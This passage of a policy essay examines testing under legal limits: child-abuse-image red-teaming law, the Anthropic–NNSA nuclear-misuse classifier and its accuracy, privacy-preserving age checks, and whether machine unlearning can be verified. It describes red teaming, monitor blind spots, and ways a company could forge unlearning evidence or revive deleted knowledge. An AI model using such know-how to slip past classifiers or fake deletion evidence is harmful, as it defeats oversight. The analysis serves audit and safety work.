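A second evaluator who read the same files without knowing METR's conclusion would also help. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it. The public still couldn't see the evidence, but it could compare the two conclusions to learn how much they depended on who read the files.

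## How can a model be tested for material that testers may not possess?

An evaluator may have complete access to a model and still be unable to run a test, because the test would produce something illegal to make. A developer that wants to know whether its image generator can produce child sexual abuse images can't ask it for one, because if the model produced one, the tester would probably have committed a serious crime. Nuclear weapons pose a related problem, because a tester has to know how bombs are built to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody build one, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

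The first test is becoming more urgent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

### What developers can check without making an image

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues set out in *Position* (2026) what each group may do with abuse images, mainly under US law. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology.

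| | Hold the images | Hold their digital fingerprints | Train software on them | Generate new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Generally not | Yes | Generally not | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hotlines such as NCMEC hold the images that people report to them, but they are not allowed to ask a model to make more. Only the police are allowed to do that, and Kale and colleagues point out that the police may lack the money or expertise to test AI models.

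Developers either test something lawful that resembles the forbidden material and draw conclusions from it, or avoid the subject. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the available methods "indirect and imperfect".

The conclusions are uncertain because image models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained a small model on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The model could still draw blonde people in glasses. They cite another team that removed 94% of the pictures of children from a training set and found the resulting model could still draw children wearing glasses. A developer therefore can't be sure its model is safe, even after deleting every abuse image from its training data and most of the pictures the model might combine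 to make such an image. The developer also can't learn from experiments with glasses how its own model would respond to a real offender.

In principle, the developer needs to know only whether the model can produce the material, and doesn't need to see the image. Image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, and Kale and colleagues suggest research into auditing a model before it finishes the picture. This might work, but somebody with lawful access to real examples would have to help build and check the audit's detector. A prosecutor might also treat the tester's request for the image as a crime, even if the model never finished it.

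Developers also face legal risk if they don't test. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, concludes that a provider can be criminally liable for abuse images its users generate. It recommends red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, as one way to reduce that risk.

### Searching a training set by fingerprint

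Training data are easier to check than a model's abilities, because the images already exist and hotlines may lawfully hold copies. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory led an audit of LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers had used it to train several image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion.

The audit relied on digital fingerprints, short codes like those Apple's abandoned plan would have used to recognise known abuse images. Child-protection organisations share the codes with companies that want to find copies of the images.

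The Stanford team used the dataset's safety scores to pick out links likely to lead to explicit images. Matching tools, chiefly Microsoft's PhotoDNA, then compared the fingerprints of the linked images with those of known abuse images. The researchers didn't view or keep the images. They reported matches to NCMEC. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to examine such material, confirmed what it could.

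The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. About one link in 1.8 million was suspect, so inspecting a random sample would almost certainly have missed the problem. LAION, the German nonprofit that published the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped identify.

Fingerprint matching is an example of a check that needs only an answer computed from the forbidden records. A fingerprint can identify an image but has little other use. It does retain some information about the image, though. In 2021 the programmer Anish Athalye showed that software could turn PhotoDNA fingerprints back into blurry versions of the original pictures, so there is good reason to restrict who gets the lists of fingerprints.

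Fingerprints match only images that somebody has already found and confirmed, so the Stanford figures are minimums. Some websites that host AI models also use fingerprints to block model files known to produce abuse images. But Kale and colleagues note that these fingerprints require an exact match, so they miss copies with even minor changes. Models can also combine what they have learned, so a clean training set doesn't guarantee a safe model, and somebody still has to test what the model can produce.

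### Britain's licence to test

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. Section 111 allows a government minister, the Secretary of State, to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The testing must investigate either whether somebody built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material or whether an ordinary tool could be used to make it.

The Act doesn't restrict who can be authorised. AISI expects the government to choose a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities.

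The regulations can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as extreme pornography, intimate images created or shared without consent, and written advice on abusing children. The original bill covered only child sexual abuse material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained the government's decision to widen it and argued that developers who can't test can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked.

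Possessing some models is itself illegal, or soon will be. Another part of the Act makes it a crime to possess a tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August. According to the government's factsheet, the testing regulations could let an organisation hold such a model to study it.

The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation and let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also require testers to pay fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. AISI and the Home Office are consulting experts on conditions meant to stop images from leaking, set clear limits on the testing and protect testers, because looking at such images can cause lasting trauma.

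Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the government must make the regulations and then authorise particular testers before it protects anyone. Until then, a developer that generates an abuse image to test whether its model can do so has no protection under the section.

A small group of licensed testers keeps the number of new images low, but it could test only a fraction of published models. Most AI-generated abuse images come from models anyone can download, according to Kale and colleagues, and offenders often retrain these models first. AISI acknowledges that checks before release can't fully prevent this. Licensed testers could, however, measure how much retraining it takes to defeat a model's safeguards, which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to release the weights.

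### The case for a safe harbour in the US

US federal law has no such route. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has made the best-known case for creating one. She explains in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) that someone who prompts a model for an abuse image is technically requesting its production, and then possesses whatever the model generates. She and her colleagues found that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and that their companies feared prosecution and bad publicity.

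US law is slightly less absolute than British law. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Constitution protects wholly computer-generated images of children who don't exist, unless the images are obscene. But appeals courts have generally refused to extend that protection to images of a real, identifiable child. A tester can't be sure in advance which kind of image a model will produce, so the distinction gives testers little legal protection.

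Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes the alternatives. The Justice Department could publicly promise not to prosecute such testing, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could cancel it. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

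State laws and company promises don't solve the problem either. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law against possessing abuse images, but that exemption doesn't bind federal prosecutors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers who test their systems in good faith, but such a promise can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution.

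Offenders might pose as testers to gain the safe harbour's protection. Mithani reports that Pfefferkorn's answer is to protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make it much harder to invoke the safe harbour falsely, but it would also let a company decide who may test its models, and independent researchers it turned away would have no protection. Britain's approach seems better on this point because the government chooses the testers.

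OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) proposes that states protect good-faith safety research, red teaming, and efforts to detect and report abuse. This protection would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. The paper also calls for clear federal protection for red teaming that involves images, in cooperation with the Justice Department.

The same document urges states to punish people who try to generate abuse images, even if the model refuses. That is a sensible way to catch offenders early, but a tester may type the same words as an offender and could be liable under such a law without producing any image. If states punish attempts without also creating the safe harbour, they could make testing riskier.

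Two bills in Congress deal with related problems, but neither would protect people who test models. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of companies that store abuse images for the police. It passed the Senate on 20 May 2026 and reached the House the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The other bill would give developers some protection from civil lawsuits if they follow a voluntary federal framework for screening their training datasets, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

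In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexualised pictures of real women and children, Pfefferkorn renewed her call in The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. She told PBS that she wasn't sure the solution was as easy as the headline suggested. The blog Pixel Envy agreed that the law should change but doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. According to Pfefferkorn, about a dozen xAI workers had told Business Insider months earlier that users were asking for abuse images, so people at the company knew about the demand without running any test. A safe harbour would help companies that want to find out what their models can do, but it wouldn't make other companies investigate.

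### Testing what a chatbot knows about nuclear weapons

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists, whoever writes it down, unless the government declassifies it. An AI company's employees generally aren't cleared to know the right answers, so they can't grade a model's answers. Government scientists know the right answers, but they can't simply tell the company which of its model's statements are correct, since confirming a correct guess would reveal the secret.

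Confidentiality also applied in the other direction when Anthropic began working on this problem in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Anthropic had promised to protect its users' conversations, so it couldn't hand them over for the agency's experts to read. In August 2025 Anthropic described how the two organisations had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones:

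1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Wired later reported that this was a top-secret cloud system, so the agency's questions and conclusions could stay inside it.
2. The agency wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
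3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
4. Working from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless.
5. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have received. Anthropic made corrections, and the two repeated the process.

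The list is useful because it describes dangerous conversations without containing the dangerous information. A person can recognise that somebody is asking how to make a bomb without knowing the answer. The agency still had to decide how much detail to include, because a more specific list would probably produce a better classifier but would also show anyone who obtained it which details matter.

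The artificial prompts contained no users' words and nothing the agency had to keep classified, so both organisations could look at the same test.

### How good is the classifier?

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal roughly what was in the test. All the errors were missed worrying prompts, so if s is the share of prompts that were worrying,

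1 − 0.962 = (1 − 0.948) × s

which gives s = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%. Real conversations are nothing like this. Anthropic itself describes conversations about nuclear matters as rare, and most of those are presumably harmless.

The absence of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the classifier rarely raises them. Suppose the test had 300 prompts, about 80 of them harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 80 right. At that rate, it would raise 3,700 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The true rate may be far lower, but 80 harmless prompts are too few to show that.

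Anthropic then tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic found that a second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who hadn't been told about it and were sending dangerous-looking prompts.

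That is encouraging, but the red teamers deliberately used worrying prompts, and a careful spy might not. In real use, false alarms are also much easier to find than misses, because a reviewer can check a flagged conversation but has no particular reason to open the others. Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. In October 2025 she told Wired that the project's foundations were weak. She argued that if Claude had never been trained on secret nuclear data, it would have little to reveal, however good the agency's questions were. A reassuring result might therefore reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than thorough testing. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive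 result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient.

Her first point is right about the red teaming. If a model can't answer any of the questions, the examiner can't tell a good set of questions from a poor one. The result also goes out of date quickly. A test of a 2024 model isn't good evidence about a much more capable model released two years later, which may be able to work out things that nobody taught it.

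The point is weaker against the classifier, which looks for people who seem to be seeking a weapon, whether or not Claude could help them. The agency's experts know from their own work what such people would need to ask. If they used that knowledge to write the list, it could be good even if they learned nothing from Claude. It could even become more useful as models improve.

Outsiders can't check whether the experts did this, because the list isn't public and the knowledge behind it is secret. The published test doesn't show this either, because Anthropic built both the classifier and the test prompts from material the agency supplied. A high score shows that the classifier follows the agency's guidance, but if the agency left out a route to a weapon, both the classifier and the test could miss it.

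A better test would use questions from cleared experts who had no part in writing the list, so that it also tests whether the list is complete. The experts could run the classifier on these questions inside the secure environment and give Anthropic only the score, which would reveal very little about any single question.

Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive national security information. This is a fair worry about such partnerships in general, but in this case the agency kept the secrets in its own environment and gave Anthropic only a list it considered safe to share.

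### When a substitute works

Artificial prompts worked for nuclear weapons because the government restricts particular facts, and a prompt can resemble a dangerous question without containing any of them. The same approach doesn't work for child abuse images because the law restricts a kind of picture. In Britain, an artificial picture realistic enough to replace a real one in a test would itself be illegal, even if it showed no real child. A direct test therefore needs somebody with permission to hold such images.

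A developer can still use written descriptions as a substitute to check whether its filters recognise a request for an abuse image, without passing the request to the image generator. This gives useful evidence about a service that the developer runs itself, but it does not test the generator itself. This gap matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filters.

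The nuclear project also relied on permission at the start, since the people who questioned Claude had clearance to know the secrets. They then turned what they knew into a list that people without clearance could use. Britain's authorised testers could similarly tell other developers which safeguards failed and which repairs worked, without passing on any images or the prompts that produced them. A small company could then fix a known weakness in its model without its own licence.

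## Can age limits and deletion rights be enforced without collecting more personal data?

An age limit requires a check on every user, unlike the licence for abuse images, which lets a few testers check a model on everyone's behalf. A website can't tell which visitors are children without learning something about the adults too. In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, finding that it "inherently requires every person, even an adult, to prove their age", as quoted by DW. According to Tech Policy Press' *France's Constitutional Council Ruling Tests the Limits of Social Media Bans*, the Council also found that the law lacked the privacy safeguards such checks need.

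The right to have personal data deleted raises a similar problem. Testing whether a company has removed a record from its AI model normally requires a copy of that record.

### The children's privacy loop

The main US law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, requires a website to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children, and any other service that actually knows a user is a child. A website that scans visitors' faces to find out their ages could therefore break the law by scanning an 11-year-old's face without a parent's consent. Leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, acknowledged this problem at a workshop in January 2026, and Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification Technologies*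 (2026) describes it as a "chicken-versus-egg" dilemma.

The law also gives general-audience services a reason not to check users' ages. If an age check identifies a child, the service has "actual knowledge" that the user is a child and must apply COPPA's protections. A service may avoid those duties by never checking, unless it learns a child's age some other way.

The FTC issued an enforcement statement on 25 February 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Promotes Age Verification in Children's Privacy Enforcement Statement* (2026). In the FTC's *COPPA* statement, the agency promises not to act against a service that collects personal information without parental consent in order to determine a user's age. The service must meet these conditions:

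- It uses the information for nothing else, and deletes it promptly after the check.
- It shares the information only with outside firms that it has reason to trust, and that promise in writing to follow the same limits.
- Its privacy policy tells parents and children what it collects.
- It takes reasonable security measures.
- It has taken reasonable steps to make sure the method is likely to be accurate.

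The service must also comply with the rest of the COPPA rule. The promise doesn't cover sites aimed primarily at children, which must treat every user as a child anyway.

The FTC has in effect replaced a ban on collecting data with limits on using and keeping it. That is a sensible way to resolve the conflict, but it offers little legal protection. The statement creates no legal rights, and the FTC can withdraw it at any time or replace it by amending the rule. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, and the FTC's promise doesn't bind them.

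Deleting photographs promptly after an age check makes the check harder to audit, because nobody can later review whether the software judged the person's age correctly. An auditor could instead test the software on volunteers of known age, which would reveal its error rate without keeping anyone else's data.

### Estimating age from behaviour

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that some of the company's principles "are in conflict". He wanted conversations with AI to have legal protection like that of conversations between patients and doctors, and wanted adults to be free to use ChatGPT as they liked within broad limits. For teenagers, OpenAI would put safety first. ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide with them even for a short story, and OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager who was thinking of suicide.

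OpenAI can't enforce age limits unless it knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the model may also use the general topics of conversation. When the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a teenager.

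Predicting users' ages requires less new data than asking everyone for a passport, but it uses existing data to infer something they may not have wanted to reveal. Users who object can email OpenAI, or verify their age through an outside company, Persona, after which OpenAI stops making predictions about them. Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the selfie or document.

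The predictions are often wrong. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would affect about 12 million of them. OpenAI postponed a planned "adult mode" with erotic content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults being wrongly placed in the version for teenagers.

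OpenAI can miss fewer teenagers by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it will then flag more adults. Suppose ChatGPT also has 900 million adult users and wrongly flags 5% of them. That is 45 million adults, about a third of everyone flagged. They can either keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions meant for teenagers or send Persona a picture of their face or passport, so estimating age can still lead to millions of identity checks even though it spares most people one.

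### What Discord lost

Appeals of this kind led to a serious leak in 2025. Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, used an outside company to review appeals from users who had sent in documents to dispute its decisions about their age. Hackers broke in, and Discord told The Record that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. According to Fortune (2026), Discord stressed that the hackers had breached its supplier, 5CA, rather than Discord itself, but this makes little difference to the users affected.

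Discord later tested Persona's service with a small number of users and allowed the data to be stored for up to seven days. Such a limit helps, but a supplier that receives 10,000 documents a day and keeps each for a week still holds 70,000 at any moment, as many as Discord lost.

### Proving "over 18" and nothing else

A digital credential can spare the doorman from reading a whole driving licence just to check an age. The European Commission has published a design and a demonstration app for this, and EU countries are building their own versions. The process works roughly like this:

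1. The user proves their age once to an approved issuer, such as a bank, a post office or a digital identity provider.
2. The issuer puts a digitally signed statement on the user's phone confirming that its holder is over 18. The statement doesn't include a name or date of birth.
3. A website that has to check the user's age sends the phone a fresh random number.
4. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid statement from an approved issuer. The proof incorporates the random number, so nobody can record it and use it again.
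5. The website checks the proof and learns only that the user is over 18.

Having the phone send the signed statement itself would be simpler, but the signature is a long, unique number. Two websites that received the same signature could use it to link their visits to one person, and an issuer that kept a copy could tell them who that person was. The next best option is to give each phone a batch of different statements and use each only once. The table compares the three options.

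| What the phone sends | Can two websites match a visitor? | Can the issuer and a website together identify the visitor? |
|---|---|---|
| The same signed statement every time | Yes | Yes, if the issuer kept a copy |
| A different signed statement each time | No | Yes, if the issuer kept copies |
| A zero-knowledge proof | No | No, unless other data give the visitor away |

Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* reports that when the Commission presented the app in April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were ready for Android but not for iPhones, which would use batches instead. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that the specifications only recommended the proofs. The Commission has since mostly fixed this. Its *EU Age Verification Blueprint* states that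 an August revision made the proofs mandatory, but a phone can still fall back on sending the signed statement, so the old weakness remains if many phones or websites use the fallback.

Credentials could also avoid the COPPA loop. A service could treat everyone as a child until they prove otherwise, so a child would never have to hand over a document or a scan. But teenagers would have to prove they are over 13, and many have no suitable ID.

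### The EU app and its critics

Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting the app. In April, the European Commission set a target of making it available across the EU by the end of the year (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). The Commission also plans to publish a list of approved providers, but according to its *Threat Model*, the detailed rules for this scheme are still being developed.

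The EU's age-verification app may soon become very important because the Commission proposed the Kids Act on 17 September. The act would ban children under 13 from social media and require supervised accounts until 15 (Reuters, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*, 2026). *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that age checks would also extend to app stores, games and AI services. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. Australia's experience shows why the Commission wanted a common system. Australia banned under-16s from social media without building one, and in a trial that Reuters reported, platforms did not ask for proof of age from any of the 50 test accounts that gave their age as 16.

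According to heise online's *EU age verification app*, the security expert Paul Moore broke into the demonstration app in under two minutes and showed that it left sensitive data unprotected on the phone. Programmers can correct such security flaws.

Moore's other objection, the relay attack he describes in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, is harder to answer. A child's device could pass the website's request for proof of age to a willing adult's phone, which would return a valid proof. Moore argues that lawmakers have misunderstood who the attacker is, because the user is trying to get around the check. The Commission replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app's goal is to prevent children's "unintended exposure" to harmful content. The app could meet that modest goal even if determined teenagers get past it.

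Strong privacy makes lending harder to detect. If no one can link two proofs, then a thousand proofs from one adult's phone look the same as one proof each from a thousand adults. In 2006 Jan Camenisch and colleagues devised a way to limit this without identifying anyone. The phone attaches a serial number to each proof,

serial = F(k, date, i)

where k is a secret key in the credential, i is a counter from 1 to n, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone without k. The phone also proves that it calculated the serial correctly and that i is no more than n. Each phone can therefore produce only n different serials a day, and websites refuse any serial they have seen before. At n = 10, an adult could help at most ten children a day. The websites would have to share a list of used serials, but the list wouldn't reveal which ones came from the same phone.

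EDRi's remaining objections are mostly about who runs the system. The specifications recommend that the organisation that issues the credentials also provide the app, which would make it easier for that organisation to watch people use them. The specifications neither require nor forbid issuers to keep records. Denmark's app contains code that outsiders can't inspect, and several governments don't plan to follow the Commission's design. The app could also exclude people who have no ID or suitable phone, or who refuse facial recognition. Cryptography can't fix these problems, but lawmakers could, by forbidding issuers to keep records, requiring open code and giving people an alternative to the app.

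### Why weights can't prove deletion

Companies sometimes have to delete what they built from personal data as well as the data itself. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete information that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent, along with any algorithms built from it. EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. The EU's data protection regulators said in 2024 that they could order a company to delete an entire model it had trained unlawfully.

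Deleting a row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a trained model is hard because that influence is spread across millions or billions of weights. The only sure way to remove it is to train a new model without the row. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed "machine unlearning", which adjusts the existing model to resemble one that never had the data.

The usual test of unlearning is a membership inference attack, which checks whether the model makes a smaller error on the deleted record than on similar records it never trained on. The company can't run this test once it has deleted the record. The person who requested the deletion may still have a copy, but to test it on a model that runs on the company's servers, they would have to send the data back to the company.

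In 2022 Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that even an inspector with the record and the full weights can't generally prove that deletion took place, because the same weights can result from training with or without the record. Suppose a company's "model" is the average of 2, 4 and 6, which is 4. If the company deletes the 4, the average of 2 and 6 is still 4, so an inspector can't tell from the result whether the company deleted anything.

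A record of the training doesn't necessarily help either. Models learn by taking many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a batch of data. To learn an average this way, the company can start with a guess w and repeatedly apply

new w = w − ½ × average of (w − x)

where x runs over the numbers in the batch. Starting from w = 0, the batch 2, 4, 6 gives an average of −4, so the new guess is 2. The batch 2, 6 also gives −4 and a new guess of 2. The next step takes both to 3, and they stay equal for ever. A company that used the 4 could produce a log that leaves it out, and every step in the log would be correct.

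Thudi and colleagues found that, on small image classifiers, training batches without a given record could produce almost the same steps as batches with it. They called substituting such batches "forging". They concluded that unlearning can't be defined by looking at the final weights, and that the only useful claim a company can make is that it followed a particular procedure.

In 2023 Teodora Baluta and colleagues examined training steps that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable because another batch could almost reproduce them. They proved that no other batch could reproduce those steps exactly, and found that small errors grew as training continued. An inspector who insists on an exact match can therefore rule out many forged logs. But graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, so even an honest company could fail the test unless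 it had set up its training to be exactly repeatable. Exact matching also wouldn't help in cases like the average of 2, 4 and 6, where different data can give exactly the same result.

### Checking the procedure instead

In 2022 Thorsten Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a way for a company to prove that it had followed a deletion procedure:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its training data, and proves that it trained its model on them.
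2. When somebody asks for deletion, the company removes their record, publishes a commitment to the remaining data, and retrains the model or runs an agreed unlearning method.
3. It proves that this procedure produced the new model, and that the person's record is not in the new dataset.
4. The person checks the proof against their own record.

Committing to the data solves the problem with the averages because a commitment to 2 and 6 differs from a commitment to 2, 4 and 6, even though both sets average 4. Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the other people's records hidden.

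Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for deletion. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into separate parts, training a small model on each, and combining the models' predictions by majority vote. With 20 parts, removing one record requires retraining only one of the 20 models. This helps less when many people request deletion. A hundred requests spread at random would have about a 90% chance of affecting all 20 parts. The small models may also be less accurate, because each is trained on only a twentieth of the data.

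A proof of this kind covers only the dataset the company committed to. If the same home address also appears in another person's record, the proof will be valid and the address will still influence the model. The proof also can't show that the company destroyed the old model or had no other copy of the data, since digital copying leaves no trace in the original. An inspector would have to look for copies on the company's systems, and could still miss one.

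### How reliable are unlearning tests?

Companies rarely publish such proofs, so outsiders usually have to test the model itself. A test can show that a deletion failed, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the deletion worked, and recent studies give several reasons for caution.

In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues ran membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a record was in a model's training data, on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. A model may therefore pass such a test only because its training data is hard to detect. The same year, Jamie Hayes and colleagues found that common tests of unlearning were too weak and gave a false sense of privacy. Attacks tailored to each record found more traces of the deleted data than those tests did.

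Unlearned information can also come back. Zora Che and colleagues restored it with 16 steps of further training. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues restored it without training, by rounding a model's weights to four bits each, a routine way to make models smaller and cheaper to run. For unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's general abilities, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained rose from 21% on average to 83%. Someone who tested the model only before rounding could easily have concluded that most of the information was gone.

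A dishonest company is even harder to catch. In some tests, users hide a distinctive pattern in their data and later check whether the model still reacts to it. In others, the company has to show that it can reproduce its retraining. Binchi Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a company could pass both kinds of test while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

A better test has to be set up before publication. Jie Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most tests of whether a model trained on a record have no reliable false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how the model would have scored the record if it hadn't trained on it. They recommended adding random markers to the text. For example, an author could invent 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to include in an article, and keep the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on the article, each string has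 the same 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest error. If the published string gets the lowest error, the model almost certainly trained on it, and if it still does after the company reports deleting the article, the deletion failed. But if the published string ranks 500th, the model may still have trained on it without memorising it strongly enough to detect.

### Remembering whom to delete

A company that sells personal data may delete someone's record in March and buy it again from another supplier in April. To prevent that, it needs to keep a list of the people it has deleted, called a suppression list. The company therefore cannot, by itself, guarantee both that it keeps nothing about a person and that it will never collect their data again.

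A third party can keep the list of people who want their data deleted, as the state does in California. Residents can use a state website to ask every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the state's list at least every 45 days. The list contains hashes, which are codes computed from details such as email addresses and phone numbers, so a broker can look for matches without receiving the original details.

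Hashing alone gives limited protection when there are few possible inputs. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, and a computer that hashes a billion a second can get through all of them in ten seconds. Private set intersection, a form of secure computation, is a stronger method. It would show a broker which of its own records match the list and reveal nothing about anyone else on it.

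### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and wanted to examine ChatGPT's logs for answers that reproduced the articles. OpenAI normally removed chats that users deleted from its systems within 30 days. The newspaper and the other plaintiffs argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

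On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. OpenAI stored the chats separately and limited access to a small legal and security team.

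The plaintiffs reasonably argued that deleted chats could leave the evidence incomplete. If users deleted 10% of ordinary chats but half of those that reproduce an article, copying would appear in the remaining chats at about 56% of its true rate. But a random sample of deleted chats would have been enough to correct this, and OpenAI could have stored far less. The best argument for keeping everything is that lawyers might later search for a particular article, which a sample could miss.

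In October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep the chats it had already preserved and continue preserving chats from accounts the plaintiffs had identified.

The parties then disputed which chats the plaintiffs could see. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed a sample of this size, but later argued that it should search the sample and hand over only relevant chats. The sample is large enough to measure even rare behaviour. If one chat in a million reproduced an article, the sample would contain about 20 examples, give or take four or five. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it missed chats from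 that period that users had deleted before the preservation order.

Removing names from 20 million conversations doesn't guarantee anonymity, because people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail to identify themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers must keep the chats confidential, but the users had no say. At least one had tried to intervene against the preservation order, but Judge Wang denied the request.

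## Which property should give way, and who decides?

Whoever settles a conflict over evidence often doesn't bear the consequences, as with the ChatGPT logs. There are seven main ways to settle such a conflict.

| Way out | Example | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a narrow exception to the prohibition | The EU's Article 4a lets companies process data on race to correct bias | Data may leak or find other uses | The people in the data |
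| Drop the demand for evidence | US regulators removed the effects test from Regulation B | Discrimination goes unnoticed | Applicants whom a model wrongly refuses |
| Move the data to another holder | Businesses store their own AI logs | Storage and staff, and a guilty holder can destroy evidence | The new holder, and victims of any attack it hides |
| Compute only the answer | Boston employers add up payrolls that nobody else sees | Engineering, and no follow-up questions | Whoever runs the check |
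| Use other evidence | Surname and address stand in for race | Errors | Whichever side the error hurts |
| Trust a few cleared insiders | METR's staff work inside Anthropic | Outsiders can't check the conclusions | The public |
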